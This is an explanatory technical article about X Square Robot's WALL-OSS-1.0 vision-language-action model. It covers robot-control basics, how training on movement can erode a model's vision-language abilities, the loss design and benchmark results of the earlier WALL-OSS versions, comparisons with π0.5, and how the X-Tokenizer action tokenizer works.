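# WALL-OSS-1.0: X Square Robot's vision-language-action model

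## What was released, and what a vision-language-action model does

WALL-OSS-1.0 is a neural network that controls robots. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements for a robot's arms and grippers. X Square Robot (自变量机器人), a company in Shenzhen, released it on 23 November 2026 with a technical blog post, "WALL-OSS-1.0：知深，行远", according to a same-day report on the Chinese technology news site ITBear, *自变量发布WALL-OSS-1.0 具身模型落地物流分拣* (2026).

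The model came with an interface, WALL-API-1.0, which lets researchers and businesses call it from their own software and connect it to their own robots. The weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run the model independently, are not yet available for download. Outsiders have already used the model through the interface. In early December, X Square gave thirty hackathon teams access to the model and robots to try it on, according to Yicai Global's *30 Teams Take Part in X Square’s Global Embodied Agent Hackathon* (2026). The teams chose their own tasks, and one group of students from Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose packing a backpack and zipping it up.

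According to ITBear's *自变量推出具身基础模型 从预训练阶段统一视觉语言动作* (2026), the company's central claim is that a single pretrained policy (the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action) can work with unfamiliar objects, tools, scenes and robot bodies, with no demonstrations of the task. 中金在线's *自变量发布具身基础模型WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026), which reads like the company's own press text, adds unfamiliar requests to the list. These kinds of novelty differ in difficulty. A cup in a new colour is easy for a model that has handled many cups, whereas an arm with different joints changes what every movement command means, so success with the cup is weak evidence that the model can control the arm. In the company's own trials on open-ended tasks, the model succeeded 55.1% of the time.

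The release includes a full model and four variants. The AR variant produces movement one code at a time, as a language model produces text. Gen can also learn from video with no record of exact movements. Lite and Nano are smaller, with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters.

### From "pick up the cup" to a movement

WALL-OSS-1.0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, such as those needed to move an object on a table. Most VLAs build on a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph.

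Suppose a robot with two arms stands at that table and someone tells it to pick up the cup. Its cameras show the cup, the things around it and the robot's own grippers. Sensors in the joints measure the angle of each joint and how far each gripper is open. The network needs these measurements as well as the images because the right movement depends on where the arm already is. An arm to the left of the cup has to swing right, and an arm above it has to come down. Camera images show the arm's position only roughly, and not at all when something blocks the view.

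The network uses the pictures, the joint readings and the words to compute numbers that the robot's motor controllers can follow, for instance a series of target positions for the joints and the gripper. Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements, in one pass, so that the arm doesn't have to wait for a new computation after every tiny step. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras and joint sensors supply new readings, and the network predicts the next chunk from those. If the cup has slid a few centimetres in the meantime, the new pictures show its new position, and the network can direct the next movements there.

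The length of a chunk is a compromise between reacting quickly and moving smoothly. The robot acts on an increasingly old image while a chunk runs, so a long chunk makes it slow to notice that the cup has moved. Short chunks update the image more often, but the arm has to join more predictions into one motion, and it may hesitate or jerk at each join. X Square Robot pointed to another weakness of fixed-length chunks when it announced a separate model, WALL-WM. In a grasp, the gripper approaches, touches, closes and lifts, and a fixed-length chunk may begin or end in the middle of any of these stages. The moment of contact also gets no more weight than the approach, even though it is when the most can go wrong.

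WALL-OSS-1.0 predicts the next chunk of movement while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the arm need not stop and wait. Each prediction takes less than 60 milliseconds, according to *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr). At that speed, a computer making one prediction after another could make at least sixteen a second. How often the robot needs a new one depends on how much movement each chunk holds. If a chunk held half a second of movement, two predictions a second would keep the arm going, and the computer could use the spare time to replace chunks early, before the images they were based on were out of date.

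### Why recognising a cup is not enough

A good vision-language model (VLM) can find a cup in a picture and interpret a request to pick it up. But as 爱范儿 explains with the same example, the model may not be able to work out how the fingers should touch the cup, how hard they should squeeze, or what to change after a failed grasp. A full cup needs a different force from an empty one, and the cup's material, its position and the objects next to it also matter.

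Some of this information is not in the picture. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or holds coffee, and the difference shows only when the gripper starts to lift it. Other information is in the picture but usually missing from captions. A caption may mention a white mug beside a laptop, but people rarely add the angle from which a two-fingered gripper could reach the handle. A network that learns from captions is unlikely to learn that angle, because it can predict the caption well without it.

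*Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper introducing the first WALL-OSS model, made a more general form of this argument. It traced the difficulty to mismatches in modality, pretraining data and training objective. In the cup example, the modalities differ because words are separate units, while an arm moves continuously. The data differ because pictures from the web mostly show finished scenes from a photographer's viewpoint, while a robot's cameras show its own grippers partway through a job. The objectives differ because a VLM is trained to predict the next word, where an odd choice may do little harm, while a robot that closes its gripper two centimetres too early knocks the cup over.

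Developers have commonly dealt with this by training a VLM first and adding robot data afterwards. That saves a great deal of work, because the model can already recognize objects such as cups. But according to ITBear's account of X Square's reasoning, the model's internal representation of the world is largely fixed by the time training on movement data begins, and the later training mostly adapts it to particular tasks. X Square instead trained WALL-OSS-1.0 on language, images and robot actions together from the first stage, which it calls native pretraining. The argument is plausible, but the amount of data also grew, so it is unclear how much the order of training matters by comparison.

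### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot

Pretraining is the first and largest part of training, in which a network learns from broad data before anyone decides exactly what job it will do. Fine-tuning is further training on data from particular tasks. For example, a laboratory that wants a robot to load cups into one model of dishwasher would record people steering the robot through that job, perhaps many times, and train the pretrained network on the recordings. X Square did something similar for a parcel-sorting line, using about ten hours of data from it.

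Fine-tuning works, but it has to be repeated for every new job. ITBear lists the usual complaints about VLAs as weak generalisation, costly fine-tuning and the need to adapt the model again whenever the setting changes. These problems explain the interest in zero-shot performance, where the robot attempts a task with no demonstrations of it and no fine-tuning on it. A model that has seen thousands of cups and shelves in training can still attempt "put the cup on the shelf" zero-shot, provided that it was never shown that task. A zero-shot result is therefore stronger evidence of generalisation when the test task is far from anything in the training data, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

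Fine-tuning also makes it hard to tell what pretraining has achieved. The X Square Robot Team's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) observes that developers almost always report results for pretrained VLAs after fine-tuning on the test tasks. A high score might then mean that pretraining taught the robot to act, or equally that pretraining gave the network a good starting point and fine-tuning did the teaching. Running the pretrained model on a robot without fine-tuning separates the two possibilities, and X Square has made such tests central to its case for WALL-OSS-1.0. The December hackathon likewise dropped the data-collection round included in earlier editions, so the teams had to work with the model as it stood.

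An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own arms, joints, grippers and cameras. X Square Robot's website shows several that the company builds, including a wheeled robot with two arms, a wheeled humanoid and a separate six-axis arm. Moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left requires different joint angles on each. If a model represented movements only as joint angles, training on one body would be of little use on another, and each new robot would need its own data.

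A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words, and it learns by predicting the next one. An action token is a discrete code that stands for a short piece of continuous motion. Once a recording of an arm has been converted into these codes, a network can learn to predict the next piece of movement in the same way that a language model learns to predict the next word. Action tokens are also relevant to the problem of embodiments, because recordings from one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots can all be converted into the same kind of code.

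### π0.5 as a yardstick

Robot models are often compared with π0.5 (pi-0.5), a general-purpose VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence. X Square Robot compared WALL-OSS-0.5 with it in May 2026 and used it again for WALL-OSS-1.0. Other Chinese developers do the same. When X-Era AI released its E0.5 model in October, 机器之心's *以未来几何推演物理交互，X-Era AI拓元智慧开源原生4D世界动作模型E0.5，真机大幅超越π0.5* (2026) said in its headline that E0.5 had far outperformed π0.5 on real robots.

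A success rate on real robots means little by itself, because it depends on the arm, the objects, the lighting and how strictly the judges count a success. Developers therefore run a well-known model on the same robot and tasks to give readers a point of comparison. π0.5 suits this purpose because teams outside Physical Intelligence can fine-tune it and run it on their own machines, as X Square did in May.

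In the real-robot comparison that X Square presented in November, π0.5 had been fine-tuned on several tasks and WALL-OSS-1.0 had not. Fine-tuning would normally help π0.5, which would make WALL-OSS-1.0's lead more impressive. But ITBear notes that the company's blog did not disclose how much data and computing went into the fine-tuning, so π0.5 may have been poorly tuned and easy to beat. π0.5 is also no longer the strongest model available for comparison. On X Square's own simulation benchmark, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored well above π0.5, though below WALL-OSS-1.0.

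### The company, and how WALL-OSS differs from WALL-B

X Square Robot was founded in December 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Wang Qian, told Robotics and Automation News (2026) that robot hardware is largely good enough and that "the real bottleneck is the brain". In a June funding announcement, X Square Robot (2026) put its valuation at more than US$2.8 billion and named Meituan, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi as lead investors at different stages. It also listed the investment firms IDG and HongShan among its backers. In August, the company was reported to have applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong. It had not commented when Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) appeared.

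The company develops more than one family of models, with similar names. WALL-OSS is the line it offers to outside developers. The first version appeared in September 2025, and WALL-OSS-0.5 followed in May 2026, six months before version 1.0. WALL-B, introduced in April 2026, is the model used in X Square's home robots. The company says it trained WALL-B on perception, language, action and physical prediction within one network. Physical prediction means forecasting what will happen to objects, for example that a cup will tip if the gripper pushes it near the rim.

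In the June announcement, X Square contrasted WALL-B with "modular VLA approaches" that join separate components for vision, language and action. That contrast fits older designs better than WALL-OSS-1.0, which also learns from all three together from the first stage. WALL-B differs more clearly from WALL-OSS-1.0 in its training in physical prediction and its intended setting, the home. In Bamboo Works' *X Square Robot’s new model tackles home-based robot challenges*, Wang said that a factory robot repeats one action 10,000 times, while a home robot has to perform 10,000 different ones.

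WALL-B is also supposed to keep learning after delivery. According to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches First World Unified Model*, it tries a different strategy after a failure and, if that works, updates its own parameters on the spot. This would be a considerable step, since the model running in a home would then differ somewhat from the one its makers tested. The same article reports that, to protect privacy at home, the robot masks personal details in its camera images on the device itself and starts up only after the user presses a consent button.

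X Square and the Chinese services company 58.com run a home-cleaning service in Shenzhen and Beijing in which robots work beside human cleaners. Since May 2026, X Square has also placed robots with families for up to a month at a time. WALL-OSS-1.0, by contrast, has been used on a parcel-sorting line at a large Chinese logistics company.

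## How the earlier WALL-OSS models learned to act

X Square Robot built both earlier WALL-OSS models by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter VLM, on robot movements. This training changes the same weights that the VLM uses to recognise cups and interpret instructions, so it can damage those abilities. Engineers can protect the weights, but then most of the network learns little about movement.

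### How movement training can damage a VLM

During training, a network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm computes how to adjust each weight to make the loss smaller. The gradient is the full list of these adjustments.

Many VLAs have two parts. The backbone, a large network that usually starts as a VLM, reads the images and text. An action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone, generates continuous movements. The action expert starts with random weights, so its first predictions are badly wrong. The gradients from those errors flow back into the backbone and alter weights that already worked well.

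Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) gave an example of this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They told a robot running π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to put a spoon in a bin, and it grasped a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone preserves the VLM's knowledge because gradients can't change it, but their frozen model scored 0%. The VLM had never trained on robot data, and the action expert couldn't get the information it needed from the VLM.

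Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks only the gradients from the action expert. The backbone learns about movement by predicting action tokens, and it keeps training on ordinary images and text. The robot doesn't use the tokens when it runs, because producing them one by one is slow. An earlier model that produced them this way needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, still lists knowledge insulation as a remedy for damaged knowledge and slow training.

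Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, trained the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer relative of the WALL-OSS backbone, on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent a steep decline. Guessing would score far above zero on POPE, so the network had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the low score doesn't show that it could no longer recognise objects.

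The effect on robot control was much milder. In simulation, a VLA that the same team trained in the ordinary way from Qwen2.5-VL-3B still completed 52.5% of its tasks. Giving it access to a second, frozen copy of the VLM raised this to 58.4%. The lost knowledge would have helped, but less than the collapse on POPE suggests, at least for tasks as simple as putting a carrot on a plate.

*AEGIS* (2026) suggests why action experts can do so much damage. Many of them use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise step by step into a valid movement. When a VLM was trained on questions about pictures, the twenty strongest directions of change carried about 38% of the gradient's energy, compared with more than 92% under flow matching. Such a concentrated gradient can overwrite features that the VLM needs for other purposes.

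### WALL-OSS (September 2025): two stages

Zhai and colleagues objected to both of the designs then in common use. In one, the VLM's own layers produce the movements, and they argued that training disturbs those layers heavily. In the other, a separate branch produces the movements and only draws information from the VLM. They argued that this leaves the link between words and actions weak, so the robot follows instructions poorly.

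WALL-OSS sits between these designs. Each layer of the network has an attention step, in which every token takes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Images, text and actions share the attention step, so actions have direct access to the instruction. In the feed-forward step of each layer, a fixed rule sends action tokens through their own network and image and text tokens through the VLM's original one.

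In the first of two training stages, which X Square called Inspiration, the VLM answered questions about robot scenes, such as where an object was or what the robot should do next. It also predicted action tokens, which describe movement only coarsely but let the VLM start learning about it without a new kind of output.

In the next stage, Integration, X Square replaced the tokens with flow matching. It first froze the VLM and trained only the new action part, so that the action part's random weights could not harm the VLM. It then unfroze the VLM and trained everything together. By then the action part was making smaller errors, so its gradients were presumably less disruptive.

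The model could also write out intermediate steps before moving. To set a table for two, for example, it could generate a subtask such as moving to one side and placing the plate there, then produce the movements for it. This helped with long jobs, where models without subtasks tended to lose track of their progress and repeatedly put cutlery in the same spot. X Square needed subtask labels for only 1% of the fine-tuning data.

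Without fine-tuning, WALL-OSS averaged 85% task progress, a score that gives partial credit, on pick-and-place instructions with objects from its training data, and 61% with new objects. Most failures came from slightly misplaced grasps, and few from misidentifying the object the instruction referred to.

In another test, the robot had to pick up a block with a particular letter on it. WALL-OSS chose the right block 87% of the time after fine-tuning that combined movements with written reasoning and practice at locating objects in images. After fine-tuning on movements alone, it managed 26% and π0 managed 9%. Language and image training can help with this task because reading a letter depends on the kind of ability that movement training can wear away. Zhai and colleagues conceded, however, that π0 remained better at precise manipulation.

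### WALL-OSS-0.5 (May 2026): three losses at once

For WALL-OSS-0.5, X Square dropped the separate stages and trained the whole model on three losses at once, a method it calls gradient-bridged co-training. The 3-billion-parameter VLM backbone processes images, text, joint readings and action tokens. An added action expert handles continuous movement and brings the total to just over 4 billion parameters. The backbone and the action expert share the attention step in every layer, and gradients pass freely between them.

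Suppose the training data include a recording of a robot picking up a cup. The model learns from the same second of movement in two ways, and from pictures and text in a third:

- **Action-token loss.** A tokenizer converts the second of movement into action tokens, and the backbone predicts them one after another from the images, the instruction and the joint readings. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. This loss updates the backbone.
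- **Flow-matching loss.** The action expert receives the same second of movement mixed with random noise and predicts how to recover the original. The loss measures how far the result is from the recorded movement. It updates the action expert and, through the shared attention, the backbone as well.
- **Multimodal loss.** Other training examples contain pictures and text but no movement to predict, for instance a question about where the cup is. The backbone predicts the words of the answer, again with cross-entropy. This loss updates the backbone and is there to preserve what the VLM could already do.

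The action expert has no access to the action tokens. If it did, it might learn to copy the correct actions from them during training and then fail on a real robot, where the tokens are absent.

The training algorithm minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = flow-matching loss + 0.01 × action-token loss + 0.01 × multimodal loss

The flow-matching loss is roughly a hundred times smaller than the other two, so the factor of 0.01 brings all three to a similar size. X Square mixed movement examples and picture-and-text examples at a ratio of nine to one.

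The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* attributes only about 5% of the change in the backbone after early training to flow matching, and the rest to the two cross-entropy losses. It also reports that the gradients from action tokens and flow matching pointed partly the same way, so learning to predict tokens also moved the backbone in a direction that helped continuous control. This is the "bridge" in the method's name. The multimodal gradient was roughly at right angles to the action gradients, so learning from pictures and text neither helped nor hindered movement much.

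These measurements suggest that the backbone can avoid the conflict by learning about movement mainly from a signal that resembles its original training. But X Square described the alignment only in words, so outsiders can't tell how strong it was. The 5% share also depends on how the losses are weighted, and would probably be smaller if the cross-entropy losses had larger weights.

### Did the backbone need all the gradients?

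To test the method, X Square trained four versions of the model from the same VLM for 70,000 steps each and compared them on five real-robot tasks. Training for all four included the multimodal loss.

| Version | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| All three losses, no gradient blocked | 57.0 |
| Flow-matching gradient blocked for 60,000 steps, then allowed | 49.6 |
| No action-token loss | 36.6 |
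| Flow-matching gradient blocked throughout | 31.9 |

Blocking the flow-matching gradient lowered the score by 25 points, a surprisingly large effect given that this gradient made up about 5% of the backbone's updates in the main training run. With the gradient blocked, the action expert learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. A likely reason is that action tokens are coarse, so a backbone that learns movement only from them does not supply the fine detail the action expert needs.

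Other teams have found the opposite. Driess and colleagues recommend blocking this gradient because it harmed their models. *Wiring Matters* (2026) reports that blocking the gradient from an added component raised average success from 85.5% to 96.2%, and that letting it through gave a worse result than leaving the component out. With the gradient let through, the model was worse at following instructions but could still reach for a unique object perfectly. The comparison with WALL-OSS-0.5 is loose because the added component predicted how objects could be handled and did not generate movements. The backbones and tokenizers differed too. Whether to block the gradient may well depend on the rest of the design, and X Square's evidence for letting it through covers five tasks and one size of backbone.

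X Square concluded that all three losses are necessary. The experiment supports this for the action-token and flow-matching losses but not for the multimodal loss, which all four versions used. The four versions also scored nearly the same on questions about pictures, so blocking the gradient did little to protect the model's knowledge in this experiment.

Action tokens also helped during fine-tuning. According to the version of the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* on X Square's website, adding the token loss raised average task progress from 62.2 to 74.0 on five tasks, and from 63 to 82 when the team fine-tuned on a single task.

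The quality of the tokens mattered too. When X Square replaced FAST, a widely used rule-based tokenizer, with one it had trained on robot data, average progress on four tasks rose from 29.3 to 48.1. The robot never executes these tokens, so the gain must have come from what the backbone learned by predicting them.

X Square also changed the flow-matching loss to measure the error in the recovered movement instead of in the predicted direction from noise to movement. This gives more weight to the noisiest examples, where the network has to work out the overall shape of the motion. An example that is 90% noise counts about 80 times as much as one that is 10% noise. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the best success rate rose from 90.3% to 96.5%.

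The finished model still lost some of the VLM's general ability. Its score on RealWorld VQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 59.2% to 44.2%. But its score for locating objects in a robot's camera images rose from 9.0% to 30.8%, on a test X Square built from its own robot recordings. The model card for the downloadable weights, *Wall-OSS-0.5*, advertises "No Capabilities Erosion", which seems inconsistent with the 15-point loss on RealWorld VQA. That loss is far smaller than the collapse Yu and colleagues measured, though they used a different test.

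### Seventeen tasks without fine-tuning

X Square scored its real-robot tests by task progress. Each task is worth up to ten points, divided among its steps, and task progress is the percentage of those points that the robot earns, averaged over ten attempts. Success rate counts only attempts in which the robot completes every step. In the charger task, picking up the plug earns two points, gripping it three, inserting it four and pulling the arm back one, so a robot that grips the plug but misses the socket can score 50 without succeeding. An average of 60 could mean six perfect attempts and four that earned no points, or ten attempts that all stopped partway. WALL-OSS-0.5's average task progress of 51.1 is therefore not comparable with WALL-OSS-1.0's 55.1% success rate.

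The table gives task progress at two points late in pretraining.

| Task | Task in training data? | After 350,000 steps | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | Yes | 96 | 100 |
| Fruit sorting | Yes | 61 | 96 |
| Ring stacking | Yes | 100 | 86 |
| Rope tightening | No | 62 | 82 |
| Cup grasping | Yes | 56 | 64 |
| Bean pouring | No | 50 | 60 |
| Toy basket placement | No | 72 | 58 |
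| Switch pressing | Yes | 38 | 55 |
| Number ordering | Yes | 56 | 54 |
| Flower arranging | Yes | 57 | 51 |
| Package sorting | Yes | 68.75 | 48.5 |
| Table wiping | No | 28 | 38 |
| Pot lid covering | No | 26 | 30 |
| Paper shredding | Yes | 18 | 18 |
| Towel folding | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Charger plugging | Yes | 6 | 9 |
| Table setting | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| **Average** | | **47.9** | **51.1** |

X Square calls all 17 tasks zero-shot, although 12 of them were in the training data. Those 12 averaged 50.0 and the other five averaged 53.6, though the two groups may differ in difficulty. Rope tightening is the most impressive of the five because a rope changes shape as the robot handles it, but X Square acknowledges that the public datasets it trained on may contain related movements.

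The model did best on tasks where the main difficulty was working out what went where, such as sorting blocks by colour. It did worst with cloth and precise insertion. For towel folding it earned about 10% of the points, the credit for picking up one of the two towels. More pretraining hardly helped, as it had already scored 9% after 50,000 steps. X Square attributes these failures to the difficulty of the tasks and to how rarely its data included the necessary movements, such as pinching the edge of a piece of fabric.

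The scores also rose and fell sharply. Package sorting lost 20 points in the last 50,000 steps, while fruit sorting gained 35. X Square compares such jumps to the sudden appearance of new abilities in large language models. One of its examples is block sorting, but that score had already reached 87.5 after 200,000 steps, then fell to 51.5 before recovering. With only ten attempts per task, chance could explain some of these swings.

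### Fifteen tasks after fine-tuning

X Square then fine-tuned WALL-OSS-0.5, π0.5 and a third model, DreamZero, on the same set of about 500 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks. WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5% task progress, π0.5 43.0% and DreamZero 33.4%. The "17.5%" lead over π0.5 in X Square's summary is in percentage points. In relative terms, WALL-OSS-0.5 scored about 41% higher than π0.5.

Nearly all of that lead came from the ten tasks that mainly tested manipulation, where WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 61.1 and π0.5 averaged 35.0. For example, WALL-OSS-0.5 scored 52 at putting items into the correct drawers, while π0.5 scored 7. On the five tasks that tested reasoning, such as matching objects or pressing buttons in a given order, WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 59.3 and π0.5 averaged 58.9. π0.5 was better at placing glasses on a rack, scoring 87 to WALL-OSS-0.5's 66.

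Using the same demonstrations for every model makes the comparison fairer. But X Square chose the tasks, and at least one of them, ring stacking, was in WALL-OSS-0.5's pretraining data. Some of the lead may come from earlier training on similar tasks rather than a better training method.

Fine-tuning on more tasks at once also helped. When X Square went from 5 tasks to 19, the average score on the original five rose from 74.0 to 83.8, mostly because package sorting improved from 50.8 to 82.75. Even after fine-tuning on all 19 tasks, the model scored low on the hardest ones, with 35 for plugging in a charger and 18 for setting a table.

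### What remained unsolved

Some of the remaining weaknesses come from the design. WALL-OSS-0.5 uses only the current camera images and has no memory of earlier ones. If a job requires wiping a table twice, the images may not show whether the robot has already wiped it once. The model also describes every movement with the same 26 numbers, which cover the position, rotation and gripper of two arms, plus the robot's base, lift and head. None of these numbers describe the separate fingers of a robotic hand.

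X Square had tested its method only with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, and it warned that the balance between the three losses might change in a larger one. Every version also started from a VLM already trained on pictures and text, so the experiments could not show whether the conflict between movement and language comes from the order of training. A network trained on movement from the beginning might have less to unlearn.

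## First training stage: movement learned together with text and images

X Square trained WALL-OSS-1.0 in two stages. In the first, a single backbone learns from text, images and robot movements together by predicting the next token. In the second, ITBear reports, X Square adds an action expert that makes the movements more precise and more efficient to generate. Unlike WALL-OSS-0.5, WALL-OSS-1.0 leaves flow matching until later, so its backbone at first learns to control a robot only from action tokens. Badly designed tokens would therefore do more harm than in WALL-OSS-0.5.

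### Why movement has to become codes

The loss for text depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct entry in a fixed vocabulary. Movement has no such vocabulary, because a gripper can be 31.2 centimetres from the robot's base, 31.24, or anywhere in between. To train on movement with the same loss, developers first have to convert it into entries from a finite list.

The simplest way to turn movement into tokens is to divide the range of each number into 256 equal bins and use the bin's index as the token. This reproduces the movement accurately but makes very long sequences. WALL-OSS-0.5 represents a robot's movement with 26 numbers per frame, so 64 frames would need 1,664 tokens. If the frames are close together in time, most of these tokens are the same as in the frame before. A network can then reach a low loss by copying the previous frame's tokens, without learning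 much about where the arm is going.

FAST, the rule-based tokenizer that X Square replaced in WALL-OSS-0.5, compresses movement before turning it into tokens. It describes how each number changes over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress pictures. Robot arms mostly move smoothly, so a few slow waves capture most of the motion, and many of the others become zero after rounding. FAST then merges patterns that often occur together into single tokens. π0.5 also learned from FAST tokens.

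The merging step makes FAST sensitive to tiny differences. In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added slight noise to recorded movements and counted how many tokens changed, relative to the length of the original sequence. At the lowest noise level, the figure was 31% for both FAST and their own tokenizer, X-Tokenizer. At the highest, it was 53% for X-Tokenizer and 145% for FAST, because the noise changed how FAST grouped the numbers. The figure can exceed 100% because the count includes inserted tokens. Recordings of two people picking up a cup in almost the same way could therefore have quite different tokens, and the network would have to learn each version separately. Another learned tokenizer scored 55% in the same test, so X-Tokenizer is not unusual in avoiding this problem.

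### Coding a number in steps

X Square Robot released X-Tokenizer on 30 June 2026, about a month after WALL-OSS-0.5, according to its website. X-Tokenizer uses residual quantization, which finds the closest entry in one list, subtracts it, and finds the closest entry to the remainder in the next list. For example, suppose the first list contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.25, 0 and 0.25. To code 0.73, it picks 0.5 from the first list, which leaves 0.23, and then picks 0.25 from the second. The two entries add up to 0.75, which is close to the original number.

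1. The closest entry in the first list is 0.5, which leaves 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23.
2. The closest entry to 0.23 in the second list is 0.25.
3. To decode, the tokenizer adds the two entries: 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The error is 0.02.

The code for 0.73 is just the two positions in the lists. A third list that contained −0.02 would remove the remaining error.

X-Tokenizer does the same with vectors of 1,024 numbers that summarise a short piece of movement. It has four lists, known as codebooks, with 2,048 vectors in each. The decoded vector is

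z = e₁[c₁] + e₂[c₂] + e₃[c₃] + e₄[c₄]

where c₁ is the position chosen in the first codebook, e₁[c₁] is the vector stored there, and so on. Four choices from 2,048 allow about 17.6 trillion combinations, yet the tokenizer has to store only 8,192 vectors. A single codebook with the same range would be far too large to store or to learn.

### One code for many robots

To let different robots share these codes, X Square describes every robot's movements with the same 26 numbers per frame that WALL-OSS-0.5 used. A robot with two arms fixed to a table uses 20 of them, ten for each arm, and a robot with one arm uses ten. For a mobile robot, the numbers also include the speed of its base. The tokenizer ignores any that a robot doesn't use.

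Most of the numbers give the position and rotation of the grippers, so these are the same for a ten-centimetre reach to the left on two different arms, even though their joints turn by different amounts. Software on each robot then calculates the joint angles.

Coding a 64-frame recording takes four steps:

1. The tokenizer subtracts the arm's starting pose from every frame. Without this step, the same reach would need different codes depending on where it began. Gripper openings stay as they are, because what counts is how far the gripper is open and not how much it has changed.
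2. An encoder network compresses the 64 frames into 16 vectors, each covering a short stretch of the movement.
3. Residual quantization turns each vector into four codes, which makes 64 tokens in all, compared with 1,664 for simple binning.
4. A decoder network converts the codes back into 64 frames of movement. During the tokenizer's training, the difference from the original recording is part of its loss.

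The June version, available for download as *X-Tokenizer*, accepts recordings of any length from 8 to 64 frames. It converts a 32-frame recording into eight groups of four codes.

Kang and colleagues trained the tokenizer on 2.4 million trajectories from 54 types of robot and recording device, grouped into 17 families of arm. The encoder also receives a learned vector that identifies the robot. During training, they hid this vector or replaced it with a placeholder about 30% of the time, so that the tokenizer can still work with a robot that has no learned vector.

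Kang and colleagues tested whether robots benefit from each other's data by training a WALL-OSS model with X-Tokenizer on five simulated single-armed robots. A joint model trained on all five succeeded 77.9% of the time under easy conditions, compared with 70.9% for five separate models. Under hard conditions, with varied lighting, clutter and table height, the joint model succeeded 74.4% of the time and the separate ones 64.0%. The joint model trained for as many steps as each separate model, so it trained less on each robot. But its training data was more varied, and they don't attribute the gain to the tokenizer alone.

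Different robots don't share the code completely. When the team mapped the encoder's vectors, movements from the same robot still tended to group together, while the matching image features were mixed across robots.

### Matching codes to words and pictures

Kang and colleagues argue that accurate reproduction is the wrong main goal for a tokenizer. During pretraining, the codes are what the backbone has to predict, so they determine what it learns. If codes only reflect the geometry of a movement, the backbone has to learn patterns that have little to do with objects or instructions. X-Tokenizer therefore had three extra tasks during its own training:

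- **Filling in missing codes.** The training procedure hides about 15% of the first-level codes, and a small network guesses them from the others in the recording. This favours codes that follow each other in regular ways, as words do in a sentence.
- **Matching movement to its setting.** A frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, converts the camera images and the instruction into features. The encoder learns to make its vectors similar to the features from the same moment and different from those of other moments.
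- **Predicting what comes next.** Another small network uses the codes to predict the VLM's features for the image just after the movement. To make this possible, the codes have to include some information about the effect of the movement.

X Square discards the added networks afterwards, so they don't slow the tokenizer down.

The fill-in task applies only to the first of the four codes. This code is meant to represent the general movement, such as reaching for the cup, and the other three are meant to add corrections. The codes do roughly divide this way. A few first-level codes are extremely common and many are rare, much like words in a language, while the tokenizer uses the entries in the other three codebooks more evenly. When the team added noise to a movement, most of the changes were in the correction codes.

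The VLM's features also contained much information about movement. When the team passed them through the quantizer and decoder in place of an actual movement, the decoded movement went in nearly the right direction, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. The largest errors came in tasks such as plugging something in or pressing a button. A picture and an instruction can suggest where the hand should go, but the last few millimetres have to come from movement data.

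The team then trained three versions of a WALL-OSS model with the same backbone and data but different tokenizers, and tested them on seven real tabletop tasks.

| Tokenizer | Error in reproducing movement | Objects located correctly in images | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.0145 | 75.7% | 73.0 |
| Residual quantization without the extra tasks | 0.0082 | 79.4% | 69.1 |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.0169 | 85.9% | 77.4 |

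The robots performed worst with the most accurate tokenizer and best with the least accurate one. This supports the team's argument, although the samples are small. On the image test, the version with X-Tokenizer answered 92 of 107 questions correctly, and the version with FAST answered 81. The robots made ten attempts at each task, so chance could account for some of X-Tokenizer's 4.4-point lead over FAST in task progress. X-Tokenizer helped most with arranging flowers and finding a light switch, which have several steps. It did worse at sorting blocks by colour, where most of the points depend on accurate placement.

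WALL-OSS-0.5 already used a residual quantizer that matched movements to image features and predicted the next image. X-Tokenizer mainly adds the task of filling in missing first-level codes. In the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, replacing FAST with the earlier quantizer raised task progress by almost 19 points, but raised the score on picture questions only from 75.7% to 77.5%. Neither paper compares the two residual quantizers directly, so it is hard to say how much filling in missing codes contributes.

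ITBear reports that X Square improved X-Tokenizer again for WALL-OSS-1.0, so the June results may not apply exactly to the newer version. Accuracy matters more in the AR variant, where the robot carries out the decoded tokens.

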